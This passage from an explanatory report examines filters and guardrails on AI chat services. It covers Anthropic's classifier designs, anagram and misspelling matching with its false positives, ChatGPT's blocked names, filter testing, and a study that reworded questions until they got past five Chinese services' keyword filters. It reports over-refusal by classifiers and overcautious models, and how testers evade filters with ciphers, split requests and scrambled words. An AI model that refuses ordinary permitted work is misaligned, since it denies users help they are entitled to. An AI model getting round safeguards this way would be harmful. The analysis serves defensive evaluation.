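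In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude service, the classifiers increased the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%. But they blocked chemistry questions more often. On a set from ordinary users, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, the false-positive rate was 26%.

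The paper's best-known result comes from a different version, a prototype. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of normal Claude traffic, too much for a usable product. The version with the small increase in refusals covered only chemical weapons, and these testers never tried to defeat it. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, which cut false refusals to about 1.74% of normal traffic. Fewer of the testers' old prompts succeeded against this version than against the prototype, but the testers had written those prompts to defeat the prototype.

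The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or invented language, whatever the content, and any conversation too garbled to understand. This strict rule makes sense for weapons, where one missed answer could be very harmful, but on the puzzle site it would block ordinary customers.

### Checking the answer with its prompt

The successor system addresses a weakness in checking the answer alone. Suppose a visitor to the cookery site asks the assistant to call marmalade "sunshine" and then asks how to make some. The answer explains how long to boil sunshine and when to put it into jars. It contains no odd spelling, and a filter could identify what "sunshine" means only if it also had the prompt.

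Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had found disguises of this kind, along with requests split into harmless-looking pieces that the model put back together. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model generates it, keeping the prompt as context. Split requests also became easier to catch, because the pieces often came together in a recognisable form once the model began to answer.

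Disguising a question can make the model's answer worse, which makes disguises less useful to the user. When the researchers disguised difficult science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The size of the difference between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggested that someone might find another that reduces accuracy less.

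The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier design, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to use it less. One version put a smaller classifier in front and passed on only what it flagged, about 10% of traffic. The final version uses a linear probe for the first check. A probe takes the internal states that the answering model has already computed, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

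p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of internal values at the current token, w and b are the learned weights, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one high score doesn't block a harmless answer.

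When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination caught more than either part alone. The separate classifiers' mistakes overlapped less with the probe's than with each other's.

Probes look especially promising for misspelt words. Yang and colleagues found that models rebuild broken words in their internal states, and Wang and colleagues found something similar for scrambled words. A probe reads those states, so it may benefit from the answering model's ability to decode the text, which a small external classifier lacks. However, Cunningham and colleagues did not test this on scrambled words, and their probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

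The table compares the four designs. A "serious evasion" is a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious evasions found | Attempts | Normal traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
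| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the original overhead was near the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Some of this saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than from the design.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The differences in robustness also depend on very few successful evasions. The designs protected different models, and the researchers replaced half of the forbidden questions partway through, so the last rows are not directly comparable with the first two. It is fairly safe to conclude that reading the prompt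 and answer together helps, and that most of the checking can be done with little compute.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ more in what they miss than in what they catch.

| Method | Catches | Misses or wrongly flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds hard to predict | Misses repetitive codes and single disguised words; flags unusual but innocent text | One pass through a small language model |
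| Characters per token | Messages encoded throughout | Misses single disguised words unless it uses windows; may miss scrambling; needs an exception for some scripts | Almost nothing |
| Semi-character model | Words with jumbled inner letters | Misses words with altered ends or outside its vocabulary | A very small network |
| Robust encodings | Misspellings that stay in the same group as the original | Misses other disguises; merges some unrelated words | Building the groups and training a classifier on them |
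| Decoding, then classifying | Any disguise the decoder can read | Misses what the decoder can't read; flags some wrong corrections | Writing out the message with a language model |
| Classifier trained on altered copies | Disguises similar to those in its training | Misses some new disguises; flags innocent questions on nearby topics | Training, then one model run per check |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Disguises that make sense only with the prompt | Flags some harmless technical questions | Small once trained, but requires access to the model's internal states |

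Most businesses that rent a model from another company can't use the last method because they can't read the model's internal states. They can still give a separate classifier both the prompt and the answer.

The cookery site needs much less than this. An exact letter-count signature catches "mramalade" with one lookup, however long the message, and does so more reliably than any of the statistical tests would. A characters-per-token check could pick out fully encoded messages with almost no computation and send them to a decoder. The site would need a trained classifier only to block marmalade as a subject, including messages that describe it as "the orange stuff Paddington eats".

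## False positives from letter-order matching

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Programmers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem. Craig Cockburn ran into it twice in 2004. Hotmail rejected his surname and at first told him to spell it with a zero, while his workplace email had trouble with his job title, "software specialist", which contains the drug name "Cialis". Filters that rewrite text make odder mistakes. In 2001, Yahoo's email service replaced the programming term "eval" with "review" to stop malicious code, which turned "medieval" into "medireview".

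In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium said a main reason for renaming a fictional god was that automatic filters kept finding a racial slur inside the old name.

Most of these filters searched for a string anywhere in the text, so comparing whole words would have prevented most of the errors. Letter-order matching adds errors that whole-word comparison does not prevent, because unrelated words can have the same letters. Any tolerance for disguised spelling carries a similar risk. In 2004, the Horniman Museum in London lost some of its email because filters treated its name as a variant of "horny man".

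### When "nerve" matches "never"

If an operator lists "nerve" and compares letter-count signatures, every "never" is a match. The number of messages this affects depends on how common "never" is. *Word Frequency in Present-Day English*, a list based on Georgetown University's AMALGUM text collection, counts 1,197 uses of "never" among about 3.5 million items. About 13% of the items are punctuation marks, which leaves roughly 3.03 million words, or one "never" in every 2,530. If the word occurs evenly throughout, the share of 100-word messages that contain it at least once is

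1 − (1 − 1/2,530)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

In a million such messages, of which 1,000 are disallowed, a single blocklist entry would cause the filter to flag about 38,700 innocent ones. Even if the filter caught 95% of the disallowed messages, only 2.4% of its flags would be correct.

Fixing the first and last letters separates "nerve" from "never", which end in different letters. It doesn't separate "trail" from "trial" or "marital" from "martial", which differ only in the order of their inner letters. Sperduti and Moreo found about a tenth as many ambiguous words under the fixed-ends rule as under full signatures, but they counted distinct words, not how often each one occurs, and a single very common word can cause more false flags than hundreds of rare ones. The table applies the same calculation to two pairs that still collide under the rule.

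| Listed word | Innocent word | Same fixed-ends key? | Uses in the corpus | 100-word messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| nerve | never | No | 1,197 | 3.9% |
| untied | United | Yes | 1,398 | 4.5% |
| form | from | Yes | 14,552 | 38% |

The figure for "United" is probably too high, because names cluster in texts about the same subject and many messages contain none. But a shoe shop that put "untied" on its filter list would still flag messages from many customers in the United States and the United Kingdom, even if the filter required the first and last letters to match.

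An operator can find such collisions before adding an entry by comparing its signature with that of every word in a frequency list. The list can be short, because in the AMALGUM data the 100 most frequent entries make up half of the text and about 2,300 make up 80%. A check against those few thousand words would have found all three pairs in the table.

### Chance matches in a sliding window

A filter that slides a window through the text, ignoring spaces, also makes accidental matches, as with "some long spoons" and "lemon". If each letter of the text were independent of its neighbours, the chance that a given window matched would follow from the multinomial formula:

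P = k!/(c₁! c₂! …) × p₁^c₁ × p₂^c₂ × …

As in the earlier count of orderings, k is the word's length and each c is the number of times a letter occurs in it. Each p is that letter's frequency in English.

The letter frequencies can come from Norvig, in *English Letter Frequency Counts*, who used about 744 billion words from books that Google had scanned. In that data, "a" makes up 8.04% of letters, "r" 6.28%, "s" 6.51%, "o" 7.64% and "n" 7.23%. For a filter that lists "arson",

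P = 120 × 0.0804 × 0.0628 × 0.0651 × 0.0764 × 0.0723 ≈ 0.000218,

or one window in about 4,590. A text of 1,000 letters, which is a little over 200 words, has 996 windows of five letters, so it contains 0.22 accidental matches on average. If the windows were independent, 19.5% of such texts would have at least one match. In fact matches tend to come in clusters, because a window that moves one place matches again if the letter that enters is the same as the one that leaves. This lowers the share of texts flagged to about 18%.

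The table gives the results for "arson" and four other words.

| Listed word | Orderings | Chance per window | 1,000-letter texts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arson | 120 | 1 in 4,590 | 18% |
| lemon | 120 | 1 in 11,800 | 7.5% |
| plum | 24 | 1 in 70,000 | 1.4% |
| instructions | 29,937,600 | 1 in 7.0 million | 0.014% |
| marmalade | 30,240 | 1 in 8.3 million | 0.012% |

Long words are much safer to list than short ones. "Instructions" has about 30 million orderings, but a random window would match one of them only about 14 times in 100 million. Letter frequency also matters. "Plum" is shorter than "arson" but matches about 15 times less often, because its letters are all fairly uncommon in English, while those of "arson" are among the eight most frequent. An operator should therefore calculate the chance of a match for each entry rather than exclude every word below a certain length.

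### Why real text departs from the formula

These figures depend on the letter table. In *ETAOIN SHRDLU and all that*, Cook points out that we can count the letters only of particular texts, not of "English" as such. Small differences between tables compound because the formula multiplies the frequencies of all the letters in the word. If each letter of "arson" were 3% rarer than in Norvig's data, the chance per window would fall to about 1 in 5,350 and the share of texts flagged to about 16%.

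Treating letters as independent is a bigger simplification. If they were independent, "th" would make up about 0.47% of two-letter sequences, but Norvig found that it makes up 3.56%. Among pairs of letters from "arson", "on" and "an" are more than three times as common as the formula assumes, and "or" and "ar" are more than twice as common. A filter would therefore probably match "arson" in real text more often than the table suggests, although Norvig counted only pairs within words and a window can cross word boundaries.

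Particular phrases can also cause false positives. Whenever "person" comes before a word that starts with "a", the text contains "rsona", which has the letters of "arson", so "Ask the person at the desk" triggers the filter. A table of single-letter frequencies can't predict how often people write such phrases. The formula is therefore useful for comparing possible entries, but the operator still needs to run the search on a sample of ordinary messages before switching it on.

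### The effect on precision

Suppose the service receives a million messages of 1,000 letters each, of which 1,000 are disallowed, and the window search catches 950 of those. At a false-positive rate of 18%, it also flags about 179,800 innocent messages. Only one flag in 190 is correct, a precision of about 0.5%. A false-positive rate of 16% or 20% would barely change the precision.

By contrast, a search for "instructions" under the same assumptions would produce about 141 accidental flags and a precision of 87%. These figures exclude innocent messages that contain the word itself, which any filter listing the word would flag.

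A blocklist normally has many entries, and each one adds false positives. With ten entries that each matched as often as "arson", about 86% of innocent texts would contain at least one match, so the operator could learn almost nothing about a message from the filter's result.

### What each remedy costs in recall

Every way of reducing these errors also lets some disguised words through. The simplest is a minimum word length, below which the filter accepts only exact matches. In Norvig's data, words of up to five letters make up two-thirds of the words in running text but only 23% of distinct words, so a six-letter minimum would exempt two-thirds of the words in an ordinary message from letter-order matching. If the blocklist had the same mix of lengths as Norvig's word list, the filter would miss scrambled forms of about 23% of the entries. It would miss a larger share on a list of swearwords,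 many of which are short. A six-letter minimum prevents the false matches for "nerve", "trail" and "form", but "untied" still matches "United" and "marital" still matches "martial".

Exempting dictionary words removes all false positives in which one real word is an anagram of another. It reduces recall only slightly unless people deliberately substitute one real word for another, since "never" is only one of the 59 other orderings of "nerve".

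False positives also depend on which dictionary the filter uses to exempt real words. "Nerve" has the same letters as "Verne" and "erven", the Dutch for "inherit". A small English dictionary contains neither, so a filter that used one to check for scrambled forms of "nerve" would flag a question about Jules Verne. Norvig's list has 97,565 words, including some German ones, and would exempt far more. But lists compiled from scanned books can also contain common misprints and scanning errors, and if one of these were a scrambled form of a word the filter looks for, the filter would let it through.

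A filter can use a language model to check whether the listed word would fit the sentence better than the one the user typed, instead of exempting dictionary words completely. In Sperduti and Moreo's test, BERT chose correctly between words with the same letters about 97% of the time. If it did as well on "never" and "nerve", it would reduce the share of 100-word messages wrongly flagged from 3.9% to about 0.12%. This estimate is rough because BERT did much worse on some pairs, but "never" and "nerve" play such different roles in a sentence that they should be easy to tell apart.

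Requiring the first and last letters to match reduces recall more than the other rules do if people scramble whole words, since only 6 of the 60 orderings of "nerve" keep both letters in place. People who want a human reader to understand them probably prefer those orderings, so the loss in practice is smaller than this fraction suggests.

The rule also reduces accidental matches in windows. A window with the letters of "arson" has a 1 in 20 chance of starting with "a" and ending with "n", so the match rate falls to one window in about 92,000, and the share of texts flagged falls to 1.1%.

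The two remaining remedies require more evidence than a letter match before blocking a message. A filter can require a second signal, such as another suspicious word nearby or an unusually low number of characters per token around the match, or it can send every match to a classifier and block only what the classifier rejects. The table compares these remedies with requiring the first and last letters to match, using the "arson" search and the same million messages. It assumes that half of the disguised words the search would catch keep their first and last letters, that the second signal appears in 80% of disallowed messages and 5% of innocent ones, and that the classifier flags 90% of disallowed messages and 1% of innocent ones. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation treats each signal as independent of the letter match.

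| Treatment | Innocent messages flagged or blocked | Disallowed messages caught | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block every match | 179,800 | 950 | 0.5% |
| Require fixed ends | 10,800 | 475 | 4.2% |
| Require a second signal | 9,000 | 760 | 7.8% |
| Send matches to a classifier | 1,800 | 855 | 32% |

The classifier gives the best precision and loses the least recall of the three. It processes about 18% of all messages, which takes less computation than checking everything but more than most operators would want for one blocked word. If the blocked word were "marmalade" instead, accidental matches would send only about 120 additional messages to the classifier.

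Running the classifier on every message without any letter matching would block about 10,000 innocent messages and catch 900 disallowed ones. Matching first prevents more than 8,000 wrong blocks but misses 45 more disallowed messages. This comparison assumes that the classifier understands disguised words as well as ordinary ones, which is doubtful for a small model. If the filter passes on the suspected word with the message, the classifier only has to judge whether "mramalade" means "marmalade" here and whether the operator would object to it.

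### Who the errors fall on

An average false-positive rate doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed among users. Someone whose name or usual misspelling matches a filter entry may trigger the filter every day, while most other users never will.

People with dyslexia are at particular risk, because the remedies above work best for people who spell correctly. If the operator blocks "nerve" but exempts dictionary words, a user can type "never" but not the misspelling "nevre". Requiring the first and last letters to match doesn't help, because "nevre" and "nerve" share those and the letters in between. Edit distance doesn't help either, because "nevre" is one swap from both "nerve" and "never". The only evidence that the user meant "never" is that it is a far more common word and probably fits the sentence better, so a filter that doesn't use word frequency or context in effect penalises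 bad spelling.

Language learners have the same difficulty, and they often mix in words from their first language. A Dutch speaker who writes "erven" has spelt it correctly, but the filter cannot recognise the word without a Dutch dictionary. Detecting the language of the whole message does not solve this if most of it is in English.

Puzzle players rearrange letters on purpose. If someone asks for anagrams of "sonar", a service may block the answer because it includes "arson". The filter has matched the word correctly, but the word appears as a puzzle solution. A puzzle site could turn off letter-order matching or send matches to a classifier that takes the site's purpose into account.

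Programmers often run words together, which is what a window search is meant to detect. A variable called "personArray" contains both "rsonA" and "sonAr", so it matches "arson" twice. Restricting the search to long strings that are not dictionary words removes most accidental matches in ordinary prose, but it doesn't help with code, where such strings are common. In January 2014, some British internet providers reportedly blocked files belonging to the game *League of Legends* for a similar reason. One file was called "VarusExpirationTimer", which contains "sex" across its first two words. A filter that recognised code could skip it or require exact matches there, but people could then hide listed words in something that looked like code.

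Short filter entries can harm organisations. In April 2024, it emerged that Facebook had been hiding pages with the abbreviation "CP", which its filters associated with child abuse images. CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, lost its page for a year.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Spelling-based fixes cannot help people who share a name with a blocklist entry, because their names match it exactly. In early December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the service would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which including the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect.

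One theory linked the block to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both professors. That seems unlikely, because 404 Media got no errors when it tried the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cites. 404 Media also reported that the error occurred when users asked ChatGPT to read the name from right to left. This would fit a filter on the model's output, since the model could put the letters back in order and trigger the filter by writing the name.

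Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six blocked names and concludes that OpenAI had hard-coded them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. OpenAI probably blocked his name because he had threatened to sue for defamation. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case, when according to his lawyers he had reported the bribes. About a month after his threat, a Techdirt reader noticed that Hood's name broke ChatGPT, a year and a half before the block on "David Mayer" attracted wide attention.

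The reasons for including the other names are less certain. ChatGPT had falsely described Turley as the subject of a sexual harassment claim, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had not contacted him. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Zittrain had not asked to be left out and did not know why he was on the list. Techdirt found no clear reason why David Faber, a television journalist, was included.

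OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection and that the company had fixed the error, according to *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald. The company would not discuss other individuals. On 3 December, *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that ChatGPT still would not write some names, including those of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber.

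The professor in the headline, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of matching. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name David Mayer as an alias. The professor's family said the shared name disrupted his travel, froze his financial transactions and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's block.

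Blocking a name prevents a model from repeating a false claim about the person and needs almost no computation, but it also prevents the model from saying anything true about that person or anyone else with the same name. Turley complained that academics could be falsely accused and "then effectively erased". Users who got an unexplained error also invented explanations for it. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on one conspiracy forum, many of them speculating about a member of the Rothschild family.

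A less damaging filter would check the answer's claims about the person and block only an accusation like the one against Hood. That requires a classifier and probably some record of which claims are false, so a company facing a legal threat might choose a list of names as a quick fix. Letter-order matching would make such a list worse unless the filter compared full names. Under the fixed-ends rule, "Brian" and "brain" have the same key, so a filter that looked for Hood's first name alone would also block answers about neurology.

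## Testing filters against disguised text

A filter can catch more disguised words if its operator lets it flag more innocent ones, so a test that measures only one kind of error can favour the wrong filter. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) complain in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails for language models, that most evaluations focus on how many attacks a guardrail stops, and that many overlook the harmless messages it blocks and the computation it needs.

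*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guardrail classifiers, reports both how often they miss unsafe text and how often they block safe text. Several, including the ShieldGemma family, made the second error much more often than the first. Among the language models tested in *SSP-Bench* (2026), those that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A test with only harmful prompts would therefore rank the most overcautious models near the top.

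### Setting up the test

The tester should first state what they know about the filter. A tester who sees only the service's replies has to guess why a message was blocked, while one who has the blocklist and the matching rules can work out which spellings will get through before sending any messages. Users who try often enough will learn some of the rules, so results from a tester who knew none of them probably overstate how well the filter works.

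The tester next writes disallowed messages in normal spelling and makes altered copies of each. For the cookery site, "Where can I buy marmalade?" would get four copies that differ only in the word "marmalade": one with its letters reordered, one with substituted characters, one with inserted characters and one with the word encoded. If the filter flags the original and misses a copy, the alteration caused the miss. If it also misses the original, the miss can't be attributed to obfuscation.

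A filter that only matches letters doesn't respond to meaning, so a tester can add harmless words to its blocklist and use only those in the tests. These words should be similar to the real entries in length and in how common their letters are. This doesn't work for a classifier, which has to be tested on the subjects it is supposed to recognise.

The tester also has to confirm that the target model still understands each altered copy. Asking the model to write the word in normal spelling is too strict, because it can understand a scrambled word and still fail to spell it. A better check is to ask a question that depends on the word's meaning, such as whether it names something people eat. The tester should count the copies the model can't interpret separately, and keep them because the next version of the model may understand them.

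An output filter needs to catch disguised text that people can still read. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a study of weaknesses in moderation systems, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) therefore asked human readers whether they could still recognise the altered text.

The harmless half of the test set should contain ordinary messages and innocently misspelled ones. It should include text from the groups most likely to trigger false flags, such as people with dyslexia, language learners, people with unusual names, puzzle players and programmers. The tester should report a false-positive rate for each group.

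This half also has to be large. If a filter flags none of n innocent messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 messages with no false flags.

Before comparing filters, the tester should set the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The tester can get almost any rate from a classifier that returns a score by moving its threshold, but a matching filter has only a few settings, so a maximum is more practical than an exact target. The tester should choose the settings on one set of messages and measure the results on another, which Zychlinski and Kainan appear not to have done.

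The final report should give recall separately for each class of obfuscation, with a confidence interval. A suitable one is the Wilson interval, which works even when a filter catches all or none of the messages. If the filter catches a share p of n messages, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

### A filter that gains recall and loses precision

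Suppose the cookery site compares three filters, all of which normalise the text first. The first then looks for exact matches. The second accepts the letters of a listed word in any order and tolerates one wrong letter. The third requires the first and last letters to match, ignores the order of the letters in between, and exempts dictionary words. The test has 200 disallowed messages, four altered copies of each, and 20,000 innocent messages. The results are invented for illustration.

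| Messages flagged | Exact match | Any order, one wrong letter | Fixed ends, dictionary exempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal spelling, of 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reordered, of 200 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Substituted, of 200 | 170 | 188 | 170 |
| Inserted, of 200 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Encoded, of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent, of 20,000 | 4 | 100 | 6 |

The any-order filter clearly has the highest recall. To predict how it would perform in use, the operator has to estimate how often people use each disguise. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 disallowed ones, of which 550 have normal spelling, 200 have reordered letters, 100 have substitutions, 100 have insertions and 50 are encoded.

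| Per million messages | Exact match | Any order, one wrong letter | Fixed ends, dictionary exempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disallowed messages caught | 730 | 939 | 880 |
| Innocent messages flagged | 200 | 4,995 | 300 |
| Recall | 73% | 94% | 88% |
| Precision | 78% | 16% | 75% |

Compared with exact matching, the any-order filter catches 209 more disallowed messages but flags 4,795 more innocent ones, or about 23 extra false positives for each extra catch. The fixed-ends filter catches 150 more disallowed messages and flags 100 more innocent ones. An operator who had set a maximum false-positive rate of 0.05% would have ruled out the any-order filter, whose rate is 0.5%, before looking at its recall.

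The example also shows why a single recall figure is of little use. The exact-match filter caught 56% of the 1,000 disallowed messages in the test but would catch 73% of those in this traffic, only because the test contained more disguised text.

The figures in the tables are less precise than they look. The fixed-ends filter's recall on reordered words is 75%, with a confidence interval of 69% to 80%. If the tester had used 20 messages and the filter had caught 15, the interval would be 53% to 89%. The false-positive rate is even less certain because it depends on just six flags. Its interval is 0.014% to 0.065%, so the test hasn't shown that the filter stays below the 0.05% maximum, and the filter's precision could be anywhere from about 57% to 87%. Testing more innocent text would help more with the choice of filter than testing more disguised words.

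These intervals assume that each message is an independent case. If all 200 messages contained "marmalade", the test would measure how well the filter recognises one long word with unusual letters, and the results might not apply to a short word like "plum". The tester should use many different words and, when calculating the intervals, treat messages that share a word as one group.

### Crediting the right component

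A tester also has to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured the filter's contribution by placing a guardrail classifier in front of two open models and sending 100 harmful requests in each condition. The system returned a fixed sentence whenever the classifier blocked a request, so the researchers could count blocks by searching for that exact sentence. They used another language model to count refusals among the remaining replies.

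When the classifier received the disguised text, it blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier accounted for only 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the researchers gave the classifier the original request, it blocked 98, but no filter in use receives the undisguised text. In another condition, the request was in an image, which the text-only classifier never received, and it blocked nothing. The system's total refusals alone would not show these differences in what the classifier received and blocked.

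Testers can easily give a filter the undisguised text by mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of a published defence, four other testing programs and the benchmark itself, and found that none could store the disguised and original versions of a request separately. A developer who reused the code faithfully would repeat the error without noticing. The remedy is to log the exact text the filter received.

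Wang, Ji and colleagues' survey recommends reporting two rates. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that also gets a harmful answer. A service can have a low attack success rate even with a useless filter if its model declines nearly everything. That may be acceptable, but the operator should know it before switching models.

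### Five Chinese services, tested from outside

Ablove and colleagues had to distinguish the effects of the filters from those of the models without access to either. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, chat services that Chinese law requires to keep certain content out of their answers.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger a filter, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to every service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, making about 6,000 requests. A program typed each question into a new chat on the service's website so that earlier questions could not affect the result.

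The on-screen response often didn't show what had blocked a question, so the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service. Qwen's error messages showed whether the block happened at the input or output stage. DeepSeek and Kimi sent a content-filter code, either instead of an answer or partway through one. Doubao and Baidu-Chat gave no explicit error, so the researchers relied on pop-up notices and on whether a search or an answer had started. In one case, Qwen's server sent the browser a complete answer to "Who is the leader of China?", but the user saw only a content warning.

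They also used the traffic to exclude refusals written by the models, so the table counts only blocks by the external filters. The models' refusals used a few stock sentences, and a question that drew one did so in only three of the five attempts on average.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
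| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

If Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input once, it did so in all five attempts, as one would expect from a fixed rule applied to identical text. Baidu-Chat had only one input block, but it often stopped a request after starting the search step, which had much the same effect. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both forms of Chinese but a largely different set in English.

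Output blocking was far less regular. The researchers counted 349 output-blocked queries, of which only 29, or about 8%, triggered a block in all five attempts. The total is higher than 240, presumably because they counted a question separately for each service that blocked it. (Their breakdown of the 29 by service adds up to 32, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion.)

Even a consistent output filter can block one attempt at a question and not the next, because the model writes a new answer each time, and one answer may include a listed name that the next leaves out. An operator can remove this variation by saving a set of answers and running the filter on them directly, but an outsider can only repeat the question. If a service blocks 40% of its answers to a question, a tester who asks once has a 60% chance of seeing no block, while one who asks five times has about an 8% chance.

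### What a successful search proves

Ablove and colleagues then tried to get an answer to every blocked question. Forty-one distinct questions had triggered an input filter and 197 had triggered an output filter. The researchers identified terms that might be responsible, changed the wording and tried again until the question got through. Software did part of this work, but it found no likely terms in 27% of the questions, so the experts suggested some. They also suggested terms that might appear in the answers. Simple wording changes eventually worked for every question.

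In the search, every question that the input filters blocked contained a term, or a combination of terms, that triggered the filter by itself. This suggests keyword matching rather than a classifier that interprets the whole question. In the output tests, 36% of the final questions contained a term that also triggered an input filter, so the input and output filters probably share part of their keyword lists.

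A success rate of 100% sounds as if the filters were useless, but the researchers counted only the final result of a repeated search. If every attempt has the same independent chance s of getting through, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A filter that stops half of all attempts has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. One that stops 90% has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30. A study that reported only whether any attempt succeeded would make the two look almost identical, although the second filter would stop many more people who tried once and gave up.

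Ablove and colleagues don't report how many attempts each question needed, so nobody can calculate s from their results. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a tester learns from each failure. Most users don't have three experts to consult. The study shows that a way past the filter existed for each question, but not how likely an ordinary user was to find one.

The study also can't measure the filters' precision or recall. The researchers chose questions likely to cause a block, so the results don't show how the filters treat ordinary messages. They also didn't know what each company intended to block. When a service answered a question in English that it blocked in Chinese, the filter might have missed it, or the company might have had a different policy for English.

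The results also cover only one week. The researchers ran a smaller check in February 2025 from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same pattern of input blocking, so the findings probably don't depend on location. But all five services had changed since January 2025, and the companies have had plenty of time since March to replace the filters.

### China's requirements for keywords and refusals

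At the time of those tests, Chinese providers had guidance from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), its official text, keeps the same figures for keywords and refusals.

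Both documents call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. It should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, such as subversion, terrorism and the spread of false information, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can choose most of the keywords themselves.

For refusals, a provider prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer even though they concern sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history, beliefs and ethnicity. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

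In TC260-003, the refusal limits are requirements, but the size of the keyword library is only a recommendation, and falling short of it doesn't affect the overall result. In the 2025 standard, both are in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks.

A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions in the long run has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals would be far too generous for ordinary traffic, because if 0.1% of requests were forbidden, only about 2% of refusals would be correct. But the questions in the bank are deliberately close to forbidden subjects, so the same model should refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

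A more serious limitation is that these tests measure models, not filters. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, and its refusal limits also apply to the model. Providers must check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or similar means, but the assessor only has to confirm from technical documents that such a mechanism exists. The standard doesn't mention testing with disguised wording. A provider could therefore meet it with a filter that matches 10,000 exact strings but misses every misspelling.

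False positives can lead a provider to suspend a user's service. TC260-003 requires providers to take measures such as suspension when someone enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, so a user who retyped a wrongly flagged question twice could reach the limit. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the limit but still requires them to set one and announce it.

### Fixed sets and adaptive tests

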